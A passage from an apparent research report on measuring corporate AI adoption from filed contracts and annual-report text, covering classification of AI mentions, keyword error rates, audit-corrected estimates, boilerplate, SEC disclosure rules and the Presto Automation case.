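It should be possible to detect an increase in shared-savings terms in filed contracts. Geis's sample had none, so a clear increase would stand out in a way that another "service level" would not. The list of performance terms that Altindag and colleagues used includes "outcome-based", but a researcher would have to add "shared savings" and "gain sharing". Companies may also omit or redact the pricing schedules where such terms usually appear.

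Some of the clauses that Mayer Brown recommends would be better evidence of automation than any general performance term, because they have little purpose unless the parties expect to use automation. In one of its models, the supplier charges by the volume of work and gets the right to automate it. The customer must approve each automation, and the supplier must immediately suspend and correct any AI bot that malfunctions. For a chatbot that answers customers, the parties might replace the old accuracy target with the average number of "hallucinations" (false statements by the AI) that reviewers find in its answers. But a right to automate is only a permission, so the supplier could still have clerks do the work.

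## What a company's statements about AI report

A sentence about AI in an annual report can be as inconclusive about adoption as a contract clause that permits automation. Some sentences describe a system the company uses, while others are about a hacker's tools, a new law or a cancer drug. Researchers who want to measure adoption more accurately have to sort the sentences by what they report, and they disagree about how to define the categories.

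### Seven kinds of mention

Nearly every match for an AI term belongs to at least one of these kinds:

- Current use: the company itself now uses AI for a named purpose. A sentence of this kind is an operational statement.
- Pilot: the company is testing AI on a limited scale.
- Plan: the company intends to use AI or is considering it.
- Risk: AI could harm the company, for example through competition, regulation or errors.
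- Product for sale: the company sells AI or something that contains it.
- Another company's use: a customer, supplier, competitor or criminal uses AI.
- Unrelated acronym: the letters stand for something else.

Only a statement that a company already uses AI in its operations is direct evidence of adoption. Yu and colleagues quote Fiserv describing its current use of AI for customer service and FedEx describing pilot tests of driverless vehicles. A bank that announces an "AI implementation" for next year has only a plan, but the keyword rule in *The Innovation Tax* counts it as an adopter in the quarter it files the announcement.

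Many real sentences are harder to classify. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote several from 10-Ks for 2024, and cite "we use AI" as an example of the vague mentions they set aside. The last example below is from slides the drug company Lilly (2024) prepared for health professionals.

| Company | Words | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Baker Hughes, energy technology | "threat actors become increasingly sophisticated in techniques and tools (including artificial intelligence)" | Another party's use, and a risk |
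| Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, investment | "the EU adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024" | Risk |
| Meta, social media | "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products" | Risk |
| Cognizant, IT services | "requires significant investment to test for security, accuracy, bias, and other variables" | Risk, possibly current activity |
| Not named | "we use AI" | Current use, but for what? |
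| Lilly, drugs | "disease progression on an AI" | Unrelated acronym |

The Baker Hughes sentence fits two kinds of statement, because the risk it describes is attackers' use of AI. Either choice would leave an adoption index unchanged, since neither kind concerns the company's own AI. Deo (2026), in *AI Disclosure in 10-K Filings*, instead builds separate measures of AI risk, strategic focus and expected performance.

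Meta's sentence is harder to classify. Meta plainly uses AI, and the phrase "usage of AI" implies as much, but in the sentence Meta only warns that the investment may not pay off. A coder who counts it as current use is relying on knowledge of Meta, since the same wording in a little-known company's report would not show whether that company uses AI. Coders who go strictly by the sentence will miss some well-known use, but they will treat both companies alike.

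Cognizant might be testing AI applications now, or it might be describing what anyone deploying them would have to do. If it tests them for clients, the testing is also part of what it sells. More context might settle the question, but a coder usually sees only a few neighbouring sentences.

"We use AI" has a company, a technology and the present tense, but no purpose. Karasan requires an application, so he would not count it. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, would. They had a language model label 24,189 passages from 9,821 annual reports of UK listed companies, and their instructions treat "we use AI tools" as adoption of an unspecified type. The two codebooks, which are the written rules for assigning labels, differ on other kinds as well:

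| Kind of mention | Karasan | Jaworski and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | Operational | Adoption |
| Pilot | Pilot, not counted as use | Adoption, if under way |
| Plan | Planned, not counted as use | General |
| Risk | General | Risk |
| Product for sale | Operational if the text describes a working capability of a current product | Adoption if the company delivers the system to clients |
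| Another company's use | General | General, or risk if it threatens the company |
| Unrelated acronym | General | None |

A company that is trying out a chatbot on fifty customers is therefore an adopter under the UK rules and not under Karasan's.

Products for sale can distort an index under both. If the supplier of Tarn Packaging's inspection cameras wrote in its own 10-K that its software picks out misprinted boxes, Karasan would count that as operational, because the AI is working in the supplier's current product. As with the robot maker's filed contract, an index would then record AI adoption at the supplier and could miss it at the factory.

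In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues searched the business descriptions in the 10-Ks of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US stocks, from 2005 to 2018. They sorted the AI mentions by hand into actionable, speculative and irrelevant. About 60 percent were actionable, a category that, unlike Karasan's operational category, includes concrete plans. In Karasan's data for 2017 to 2022, only 25.8 percent of AI passages were operational. Adding his pilots and plans raises the figure to 33.6 percent, so the treatment of plans explains only a small part of the gap. The choice of text probably matters more, because business descriptions are mainly about the company itself, whereas Karasan searched whole filings, including the risk factors.

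Basnet and colleagues also found that companies gained market value relative to their assets after actionable mentions of AI, but not after speculative or irrelevant ones. Investors may have been able to tell definite projects from vague ones. The actionable category includes both plans and working systems, though, so the result does not show whether investors were rewarding the use of AI.

### Claims about the company's own AI

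The July 2026 study *What Corporate AI Text Measures* uses a coarser sorting for a much larger set of companies. The researchers classified 185,551 documents, of which 138,606 fall within the periods between 2015 and 2025 when the 6,934 companies in the analysis were listed. Their indicator has three states:

- A1: a substantiated claim about the company's own AI
- A2: a weak claim about the company's own AI
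- A3: no valid claim about the company's own AI

A working system belongs in A1, a tentative plan would presumably go in A2, and the Baker Hughes sentence belongs in A3.

Human readers checked a sample and found that precision for A1 was 0.493 with the keywords and 0.940 with the full set of rules. But a very strict rule that accepted only the plainest sentences could also reach 0.940 while missing most companies that use AI.

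Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues got about 99 percent for similar keywords because they asked only whether the text concerned AI, a test that the Baker Hughes sentence passes. Even this easier test can give much worse results with a different word list. Jaworski and Sutton checked 474 passages found by their keyword search, and 165 (35 percent) were not explicitly about AI. Their list includes "ML", which can mean megalitres in a water company's report, "LLM", which is also a law degree that directors list in their biographies, and "autonomous" and "multimodal", which are ordinary words in transport. They matched "AI" only in capitals, which excluded words such as "Shanghai". The passages came from 30 reports by 15 companies, so one or two water companies could account for many of the errors.

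*What Corporate AI Text Measures* found that the share of company-years (one company in one year) with a keyword match exceeded the share with a substantiated claim by a median of 21.3 percentage points. With a gap of that size, if 50 percent of companies had a keyword match, about 29 percent would have a substantiated claim.

The main cause of the gap shifted over the years from accidental matches to discussion of other organizations, so a partial fix could make the measured trend less accurate. For example, a researcher might count "AI" only in documents that also spell out "artificial intelligence". This rule would remove many false matches from 2016 but few from 2024, when the typical error is a sentence about competitors that uses the full term. The cleaned index would start lower and end at almost the same level, so it would show faster growth than the uncleaned one.

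The researchers also looked at whether companies move in order from weak claims to substantiated ones. Weak claims did tend to come first, but 77.0 percent of the companies that made a substantiated claim (A1) had no earlier weak claim (A2). Some companies may not write about a project until it works. Others may have made vague statements before 2015 or before listing, which the data would not include. Either way, weak claims are a poor early sign of adoption.

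The researchers tested whether the sorting adds information by comparing the text measures with AI patents published later. Raw keyword exposure had no detectable association with later patents, whereas claims about the company's own AI were associated with them. This is a reasonable test of whether the claims reflect technical activity, but a company that buys its AI, as Tarn did, may never file a patent. The three-state measure fitted the data better than keywords for the companies used to estimate the model but predicted no better for other companies, so part of the improvement may be specific to that sample.

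Galani studied companies in the Fortune Global 500 and found no material association between the frequency of AI disclosure and short-term changes in revenue, profitability or employment. Unsorted counts did no better in this test than in the patent test, although even real adoption might not change a large company's revenue within a year or two.

### Counting systems in use

Karasan estimated how much of the growth in AI text comes from operational statements. He studied companies that were in the S&P 500 at any time from 2017 to 2025, not only those successful enough to be in it at the end. His 33,064 filings from 653 companies consist of 4,175 annual reports, 12,648 quarterly reports and 16,241 current reports. After a keyword search, he kept 26,279 passages for analysis.

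A passage counts as operational if it meets four conditions:

1. The company filing the report, or one of its units, is the one using the technology.
2. The passage identifies an AI technology.
3. It states an application, meaning what the technology does and to what.
4. It establishes that the use is current or that the company has completed the implementation.

A statement that the company uses machine learning to route customer requests meets all four criteria, but a statement that it plans to build the same system does not meet the last. Announcing a product, naming it or reporting its sales is not enough unless the passage describes AI operating in the product.

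Karasan had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classify every passage three times with different random settings. The final label was operational only if at least two runs chose that label and cited overlapping words in the passage as support. This removes some erratic answers, but not errors that the model repeats every time. Karasan treats agreement as a decision rule, not as the probability that a label is correct.

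He had decided in advance to use the model's labels uncorrected only if their precision reached 85 percent, but precision was 80.6 percent and recall was only 56.6 percent.

To correct these errors, Karasan used human labels for 1,000 passages. The first 200 came from a trial run on 2,000 passages, from which he deliberately oversampled those that the model had labelled operational or had probably missed. He drew the other 800 at random within 150 groups, defined by the model's label, the period, the filing type and the company's sector. The fraction of passages checked was much larger in some groups than in others, so he had to weight the results.

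Let N be the number of passages. For each passage, ŷ is 1 if the model labelled it operational and 0 if not, and y is the same for the human label. The probability that a passage was drawn for the audit is π. The corrected share is

p = [ sum of ŷ over all N passages + sum of (y − ŷ) over the first 200 + sum of (y − ŷ) ÷ π over the other 800 ] ÷ N

The calculation starts with the number of passages that the model labelled operational. Human labels replace the model's for the first 200 audited passages. For each of the other 800, the difference between the human and model labels is multiplied by the number of passages that the audited one represents, then added to the count. The result is divided by the total number of passages. If the audit covered 10 of the 650 passages in a group, for example, π is 10 ÷ 650 and each audited passage represents 65, so finding one operational passage that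 the model had missed adds 65 to the count.

The model labelled 3,049 passages operational. The correction removes an estimated 590 that were not and adds 1,886 that the model missed:

3,049 − 590 + 1,886 = 4,345

Dividing by 26,279 gives 16.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14.0 to 19.0 percent, against the model's uncorrected 11.6 percent.

The model's labels cancel out of the formula for the overall share because all passages within any one of the 150 groups have the same model label. Whatever those labels add to the first sum, the weighted differences subtract. The overall share is therefore a weighted average of the human labels, and the model affects only which passages people read. Its low recall does not bias the 16.5 percent figure, but it matters more for results by year, because the groups do not follow calendar years.

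The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the human labels, and heavily on a small number of them. In 22,703 of the passages available for the second stage, none of the model's three runs found operational use. The audit covered 350 of these, so each audited passage represents about 65 on average. The other passages that the model rejected can account for at most 527 of the 1,886 missed ones, so at least 1,359, or 31 percent of the corrected total, must come from this large group. At the average weight, those 1,359 correspond to only about 21 human judgments, though the exact number depends on which groups the judgments fall in.

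One person supplied the main labels, labeling the first 200 passages without seeing the model's answers. An AI-assisted review then changed 126 labels in 68 of those passages. Each passage has several labels, for features such as the function and the intended outcome, so it is unknown how many switched between operational and not operational. Karasan's records also do not show whether AI helped to correct the labels for the other 800. Using an alternative set of corrected labels for 300 passages lowers the overall share to 15.7 percent, which is reassuring, but that set started from the same original annotations and so does not measure agreement between independent readers. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it would not show whether the annotator read borderline sentences generously.

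### Dilution and displacement

Karasan compared filings from 2017 to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025, using the corrected estimates:

| Measure | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3 times |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3 times |
| Other AI passages per 100 filings | 21.76 | 160.44 | 7.4 times |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% | −12.31 points |

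The growth multiple for AI text was about twice that for operational text. About 139 of the 156 additional AI passages per 100 filings (89 percent) did not report current use.

Karasan distinguishes two ways in which the operational share can fall. Under displacement, other passages about AI replace reports of use, so the number of operational passages per filing also falls. Under dilution, which the S&P 500 filings show, operational passages become more common, but other AI passages increase faster. Suppose Tarn's filings go from four AI passages, two of them about its cameras, to twenty. If four of the twenty describe the cameras, the operational share has fallen from 50 to 20 percent by dilution. If only one does, the share has fallen to 5 percent by displacement.

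To see how the two movements combine, write A for AI passages per 100 filings and p for the operational share. Operational passages per 100 filings are A × p. Karasan splits the change between the two periods into a part due to A, valued at the average share, and a part due to p, valued at the average number of AI passages:

(185.38 − 29.31) × (0.2576 + 0.1345) ÷ 2 = +30.60

(0.1345 − 0.2576) × (29.31 + 185.38) ÷ 2 = −13.21

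The sum is +17.39, equal to the rise from 7.55 to 24.94 operational passages per 100 filings. The extra AI text would have added 30.60 operational passages per 100 filings if it had contained operational statements at the average rate of the two periods. The lower share of operational statements reduced that increase by 13.21, or 43 percent.

Using averages doesn't affect the net change, but it does affect how that change splits into a potential increase and a lost part. Valuing the extra text at the earlier share gives +40.20 and −22.82, so the lost part is 57 percent of the potential increase. The later share gives +20.99 and −3.61, or 17 percent. Karasan's averages are a sensible compromise between the periods, but the 43 percent depends on that choice and doesn't measure how many reports of use companies would otherwise have made.

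A change in the mix of filings could also lower the operational share, for example if more AI passages came from sectors that seldom describe their own systems. Karasan checked this by separating changes within each combination of sector and filing type from changes in the mix. The share fell 13.39 points within the combinations, while the change in mix added 1.10 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. In annual reports alone, the share fell from 26.22 to 14.93 percent, so the fall is not caused by including brief current reports, which rarely mention AI.

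General or uncertain text rose from 66.4 percent of AI passages in the earlier period to 80.6 percent in the later one. Plans fell from 7.0 to 6.0 percent and pilots from 0.8 percent to none in the audit, so the extra text was not mainly about the future. The general or uncertain category combines risk warnings, market commentary, other companies' use of AI, unrelated acronyms and passages that the annotator could not place. The figures do not show which of these grew. A warning about a real danger can be useful to investors even though it is not evidence of adoption.

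General discussion also rose first. AI passages went from 44.29 per 100 filings in 2022 to 71.24 in 2023, while operational passages barely changed, from 8.87 to 8.76. Operational passages then jumped to 25.25 in 2024 and 39.26 in 2025. A delay of a year is plausible because companies need time to put a system to work, but Karasan does not test it. The operational share of AI passages may have started falling before the boom in generative AI. It was about 30 percent in 2019 to 2021 and works out to 20 percent for 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. The yearly estimates are less reliable than those for the two periods, so this early drop may be noise.

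In UK reports, too, general talk about AI mostly appeared alongside more specific mentions. Jaworski and Sutton found general or ambiguous mentions in 12.2 percent of reports published in 2020 and 56.1 percent of those published in 2025, but the share with only such mentions stayed between 5 and 7 percent. The more specific mentions could be risk warnings as well as reports of use. The share of reports with an adoption passage rose from 13.8 to 45.2 percent.

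That adoption figure may be too high. In the 474 passages the researchers checked, the model found 97 percent of the true adoption passages, but only 57 percent of the passages it labelled as adoption were correct. At these rates, it labelled about 250 passages as adoption when only 147 were, and it wrongly gave the label to nearly two-thirds of the passages that concerned AI but not adoption. One mislabelled passage is enough to count a whole report as disclosing adoption, so as reports contain more AI passages of any kind, more of them will be counted by mistake. These error rates may not apply to the full set of reports, because the version of the model that the researchers tested may have differed from the one behind the published trends. In the check, the model wrongly labelled 40 passages as describing harm that AI had caused, but only nine of all 24,189 passages have that label.

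Several passages can describe the same system, so the number of operational passages in Karasan's data could triple without three times as many companies using AI. As a rough check, he counted the company-years with at least one passage that the model labelled operational. There were 398 in the six years before 2023 and 373 in the three later years, an increase from about 66 to 124 a year. Their share of company-years with any AI passage fell from 50.5 to 38.0 percent. Based on the model's uncorrected shares, there were about 1,211 operational passages in the earlier period and 1,838 in the later one, or 202 and 613 a year. Each company-year with any such passage had about 3.0 of them in the earlier period and 4.9 in the later one. By this measure, the yearly number of operational passages tripled because nearly twice as many companies reported using AI and each wrote about 60 percent more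 passages about it.

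## Boilerplate, legal rules and incentives to mention AI

In the filings Karasan studied, about nine in ten of the additional AI passages after 2022 did not report current use. Such text can spread, and move an adoption index, without any change in the number of companies using AI. Lawyers copy each other's wording, regulators change what companies have to write about, and investors, courts and regulators reward or punish companies for mentioning AI.

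Suppose that 20 percent of companies use AI in two different years, and that a search flags 60 percent of the users in both. In the first year it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the non-users. By the second year AI has become a standard topic, and it wrongly flags 30 percent of them. The measured shares are

first year: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

second year: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.36

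The index rises from 20 to 36 percent even though no additional company has adopted AI. The first year's figure is correct only because the 8 points of missed users equal the 8 points of false positives. A researcher who checked that year against a perfect survey would conclude that the method works. Correcting the second year with the first year's error rates moves the estimate further from the true 20 percent, to (0.36 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 52 percent. The correction helps only if researchers re-estimate the error rates for each period.

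### Copied text

Annual reports contain a lot of repeated text, and more than they used to. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 annual reports (10-Ks) that 10,452 companies filed for 1996 to 2013. They measured boilerplate (standard wording that many companies share), stickiness (a company's reuse of its own text from the year before) and redundancy (repetition within one report). All three rose almost every year, while the median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a summary of the research on CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that the median report for 2013 contained about 3,300 words repeated verbatim from another section. The trend continued after 2013. BloombergQuint puts the typical report at more than 60,000 words in 2017, with less of the text changing from one year to the next.

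These kinds of repetition affect an index differently. Redundancy raises the number of matches per report but doesn't change prevalence, because it can't add matches to a report that had none. Stickiness preserves old matches, so if Tarn Packaging, the invented box maker, removed its inspection cameras and nobody revised the business description, the index would still count it as a user. Boilerplate distorts prevalence the most, because it puts the same sentence into the reports of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

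Copying is easy because the same law firms advise many companies, and because anyone can read a competitor's risk factors on EDGAR. Companies also have little reason to remove a warning once it is in. Tarn's lawyers would gain nothing by deleting their 2024 warning about AI regulation, and would look careless if a regulator fined the company the next year. Jaworski and Sutton also cite a legal scholar's concern that companies can now use generative AI to write these passages, which would make standard wording even easier to produce.

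The evidence on contracts is less systematic, but lawyers know the problem of copied boilerplate well from government bonds. In 2000 a Brussels court let a creditor of Peru use a standard clause on the equal ranking of debts in a way that much of the market had not expected, but lawyers kept copying the clause into new bonds for more than a decade. Technology contracts have smaller examples, such as the wording from the superseded European directive in Odaseva's 2018 addendum.

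Sticky contract terms can make measured adoption too low or too high. A supplier that signs every customer on a 2015 template may run its whole service on AI by 2026 without an AI term in any of its contracts. If a customer's lawyers add a ban on generative AI to every template, the ban will appear even in contracts for goods such as gravel, where it doesn't indicate AI use.

### Rules about risk

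In 2005, the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual and quarterly reports as well as share prospectuses. Paul Atkins, a commissioner at the time and now the agency's chair, said in a February 2026 speech that regulators had expected "two or three pages", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an average of 13 pages in recent Fortune 500 reports.

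Dyer and colleagues traced the growth of the whole 10-K to a few such rules. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets at current market prices. Text on each of these topics jumped in the years when the corresponding rule took effect. Company size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits helped explain why some reports were longer than others, but not why reports in general grew.

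The increase also appeared at companies for which the new requirements mattered less, and their text was often especially generic and repetitive. A rule that makes every company write about a subject therefore produces the least informative text from those with the least to report. This text is likely to cause false positives in an adoption index.

A Japanese reform of risk reporting had a similar result. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026) compared risk sections before and after the reform. Their average length rose by 0.49 on what looks like a natural logarithm scale, which would mean they grew by about 63 percent. The share of boilerplate stayed at 33 percent, so the amount of boilerplate grew about as fast as the sections did. The measure of specific detail fell slightly, from 0.055 to 0.049.

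In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the American version by changing Regulation S-K. A company whose risk factors run past 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two pages. Risks that could apply to any company must go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". According to Corporate Compliance Insights, most companies kept their long sections because they rely on detailed warnings to defend against securities fraud claims. The summary complicates word counts, since one AI risk can now match twice. The new heading makes filtering easier, because a company that puts its AI warning there has classified it as generic, and a researcher can drop it without judging the wording.

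Risk factors also take up more of a researcher's data than their page count suggests. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (2026), a study of sentiment in the reports of 94 companies, found that the risk section made up 10 to 15 percent of a filing's length but about 57 percent of the words left after cleaning. The share would differ with other cleaning methods, but a researcher who uses a dataset that someone else cleaned may be measuring mostly risk factors without knowing it.

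### Guidance and proposals on AI

No SEC rule specifically requires companies to report their use of AI, but the general rules require them to disclose AI matters that are material. SEC staff have gone further in their comments. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2024 staff statement that companies should, among other things, define what they mean by AI, describe risks particular to the company and have support for their claims in their next reports. Such comments can change what companies write even when the rules stay the same. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about cyber risks, though researchers still disagree about whether the text got better.

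In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in current disclosures and wanted companies to define AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report on material deployments. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting because existing rules already cover whatever is material. At the end of October 2026, neither the staff guidance nor the committee's proposal was a Commission rule, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

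The committee's draft still matters to researchers because of where it would have put the new text. According to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), the draft named four existing items, on the business description, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion. Researchers treat two of these sections as better evidence of use. If the SEC ever made the idea a rule, AI text in those two sections would jump in a single filing season. Many of the new statements would be true reports of use, so recall would rise too, but the jump would come from the rule rather than from an increase in AI adoption.

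Atkins wants to shorten risk factors. One idea under discussion is a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from lawsuits over risks they leave out. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that companies told the SEC their risk sections grew because long ones curb opportunistic lawsuits. If they are right, a safe harbour could lead companies to drop many AI warnings at once. An index that counts AI mentions across the whole report would then fall even though companies were using AI as before.

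### AI in the risk factors

The fullest evidence on AI warnings in 10-Ks comes from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, whose 30,000 reports came from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mention AI has grown in both main sections, but by very different amounts:

| Where the 10-K mentions AI | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 13% | 51% |
| Business description | 12% | about 24% |
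| Risk factors | 4% | 43% |

In 2020, about twelve of every thirteen companies that mentioned AI did so in the business description. By 2024 fewer than half did, and half mentioned it in the risk factors but not in the business description. A chart of the number of companies mentioning AI therefore starts as a count of companies describing AI in their business and ends largely as a count of companies warning about it.

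Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take the growth in business mentions as a sign of AI's growing role in operations. This is reasonable, although some of those mentions are about products for sale. The industry figures support treating risk mentions differently. Banks and real estate companies seldom mention AI as part of their business but often warn about it, and their warnings rose sharply between 2022 and 2024.

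To see what the warnings were about, the researchers read 444 risk sentences in the 2024 reports of 50 companies. The sample combined the ten largest US technology companies, a random group of 20, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time and only as a risk. Two researchers labelled every sentence independently and agreed on 82 to 95.5 percent of the labels, depending on the category. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, including uncertain regulation, the cost of compliance and the danger of falling behind. A company can face these risks without using AI. The researchers found broad boilerplate in every group, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how much.

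Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure how much of the AI risk disclosure in UK reports is boilerplate. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent of those published in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. They had a language model grade the text as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Boilerplate text could appear unchanged in any report, moderate text identified a risk area without explaining it, and substantive text described a mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or targets. In 2025, only 67 of the 643 reports that mentioned an AI risk were graded substantive, which is 10.4 percent of them and 4.3 percent of all reports.

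About 11 percent were boilerplate, and the remaining 78.5 percent were moderate. The apparent conflict with the American finding that boilerplate is common may come mostly from how boilerplate is defined. The study's example of moderate text is a sentence warning that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance obligations, which thousands of companies could print unchanged. For an adoption index, most of the moderate group is probably as uninformative as the boilerplate.

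Many more reports mention an AI risk now than in 2023, but the share of these that give substantive detail has barely changed, at about 10 percent.

A comparison of London's two main markets suggests that rules and scrutiny considerably affect what companies report about AI. Companies on the Main Market mostly have to follow the UK Corporate Governance Code or explain why they do not. AIM, the market for smaller companies, has lighter requirements. In 2025, 55.6 percent of Main Market reports and 30.4 percent of AIM reports described AI adoption, a ratio of less than two to one. For AI risk, the figures were 57.8 and 6.4 percent, a ratio of nine to one. AIM companies are smaller, which could explain part of both gaps, and the sample has only 171 AIM reports. But for size to explain the difference between the gaps without the rules, it would have to affect mentions of AI risk far more than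 mentions of AI adoption.

### Why companies mention AI

Investors give companies a reason to write about AI. After the release of ChatGPT, stocks that Ante and Saggu classed as AI stocks by counting words gained more than others, and a company can join such a group just by using the words. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, found that companies with more AI staff were more likely to discuss AI in their 10-Ks between 2010 and 2023, so the disclosures had some substance. But among companies with the same level of AI staff, those that were larger, younger or more highly valued were also more likely to discuss it. If share prices rise across a sector, its companies may therefore write more about AI without hiring more AI staff.

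Computer programs now read company filings, and Allee, DeAngelis and Moon (2018) studied how easily they can process them. A fund that picks AI stocks by counting words uses one such program. A drafter who knows this might change last year's "scheduling software" to "AI-driven scheduling". The incentive to do so grows with the amount of money that follows a word-based index, so using the index could make it less accurate.

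Shareholders have sued companies for failing to disclose risks from the companies' own AI, which encourages companies to add AI risk factors as an easy defence. A warning that cites hackers, regulators, competitors and faulty output covers most of what could go wrong with AI, and a company can include it whether or not it uses AI.

### Automation that relied on people

Some companies have overstated their AI capabilities. The SEC's best documented case of this kind concerns Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking.

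The SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how Presto's ordering system worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. Off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered the order, and the system then read a confirmation back to the customer. In the first version of Presto's own technology, people entered every order. A later version, which the company began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70 percent of orders. Presto also reported that its system completed more than 95 percent of orders without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that investors were hearing about accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

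Nobody could have caught this from the filings alone. Presto's statement named a technology, gave a current purpose and described a working product, so a careful annotator would probably have labelled it operational, and any precision figure based on human reading would then have counted that label as correct. Presto did use AI for speech recognition, so an index of any AI use would have classified it correctly, but an index of automated order taking would not have.

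Such cases should make companies more careful about boasting, which would lower the false-positive rate and bring an index down with no fall in use. They may also lead cautious lawyers to cut true statements that would be tedious to substantiate, which would lower recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that scrutiny of exaggerated claims may be one reason why more companies now describe AI as a risk than as part of their business. They don't test the idea, but it fits the incentives, since companies promise nothing when they warn of a risk.

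Pressure for fuller disclosure has the opposite effect. In October 2026, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and wanted investors to have accurate information about material matters. He warned that enforcement would follow where companies fail to provide it (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). A company that adds detail in response might describe systems it had never mentioned before, and an index would record them as new.

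### Use that companies leave out

Many companies that use AI have no reason to mention it. A bank that has used statistical learning to catch card fraud for decades may regard it as routine. A trading firm won't describe the model it relies on to make money. Tarn's cameras save too little to matter to shareholders. Jaworski and Sutton point out that companies describe AI in terms that keyword lists miss, such as "intelligent systems" or the brand name of an in-house platform. Even among the UK reports that mentioned AI in 2025, only 29 percent named or referred to an outside AI supplier.

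The effect of the materiality filter is clearest for AI failures, because news reports provide an independent record of them. For *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 publicly documented AI incidents involving 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks from the following 12 months. The filings specifically mentioned only four incidents and referred to three more through a legal consequence. For 278 of the other 300, the filings had only generic language about a similar technology or harm, and that language matched both in only 84 cases. The incidents that companies reported tended to have a large financial or legal effect, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow.

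The 1.3 percent figure should not be applied to ordinary use, because four technology and car companies account for 238 of the incidents and companies have more reason to keep quiet about failures than successes. But if companies can leave a public failure out of a year of filings, they can also leave out a working chatbot in the accounts department.

Companies that use AI may become less likely to mention it as it becomes ordinary, just as they do not report in a 10-K that they use email. Suppose that adoption rises from 20 to 50 percent, recall falls from 60 to 25 percent as a result, and the false-positive rate stays at 10 percent. The measured share then falls from 20 percent to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 17.5 percent, even though actual adoption has more than doubled.

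### Tests for a change in disclosure practice

The simplest check is to keep the word list fixed, which rules out growth caused by the researcher adding terms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used one list for all five years, so added terms do not explain the nearly fourfold rise in mentions they found. A fixed list can also expose relabelling if it includes the older names. Cao and colleagues found that "business intelligence" and "data mining" were among the most frequent terms on their list from 2010 to 2013, that "big data" joined them in the middle of the decade, and that "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" took the top two places from 2018. If "business intelligence" disappears from a company's reports in the year that "AI" first appears, the company may have renamed its software. But a fixed list can't correct for companies using the same words more freely.

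Another check is to look at what the same company says elsewhere. Altindag and colleagues did this for contracts with their placebo test on credit agreements. For annual reports, earnings calls are a natural comparison because no SEC rule requires executives to list risks on them. If mentions of AI increase in a company's 10-K but never appear on its calls, its lawyers are the likely source. If mentions increase in both, a rule specific to the 10-K is a poor explanation, but fashion is still a good one, because executives and analysts follow the same news.

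Splitting the report by section removes most of the effect of warnings. When only business descriptions are counted, the increase in American reports is a doubling rather than a near quadrupling. The split is imperfect because companies discuss the same subject in several sections. Dyer and colleagues found substantial discussion of the three topics behind the growth of the 10-K, including risk factors, in five major sections. The split also does nothing about marketing language in the business description, and guidance like the committee's would make it less effective still.

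Deleting sentences repeated within one report is harmless for most purposes, but deleting sentences that a company carried over from the previous year can remove statements that are still true. If Tarn describes its cameras in the same words in 2025 and 2026, the deletion would wrongly make it a non-user in 2026. Carried-over sentences should count towards the number of users but not the number of new users.

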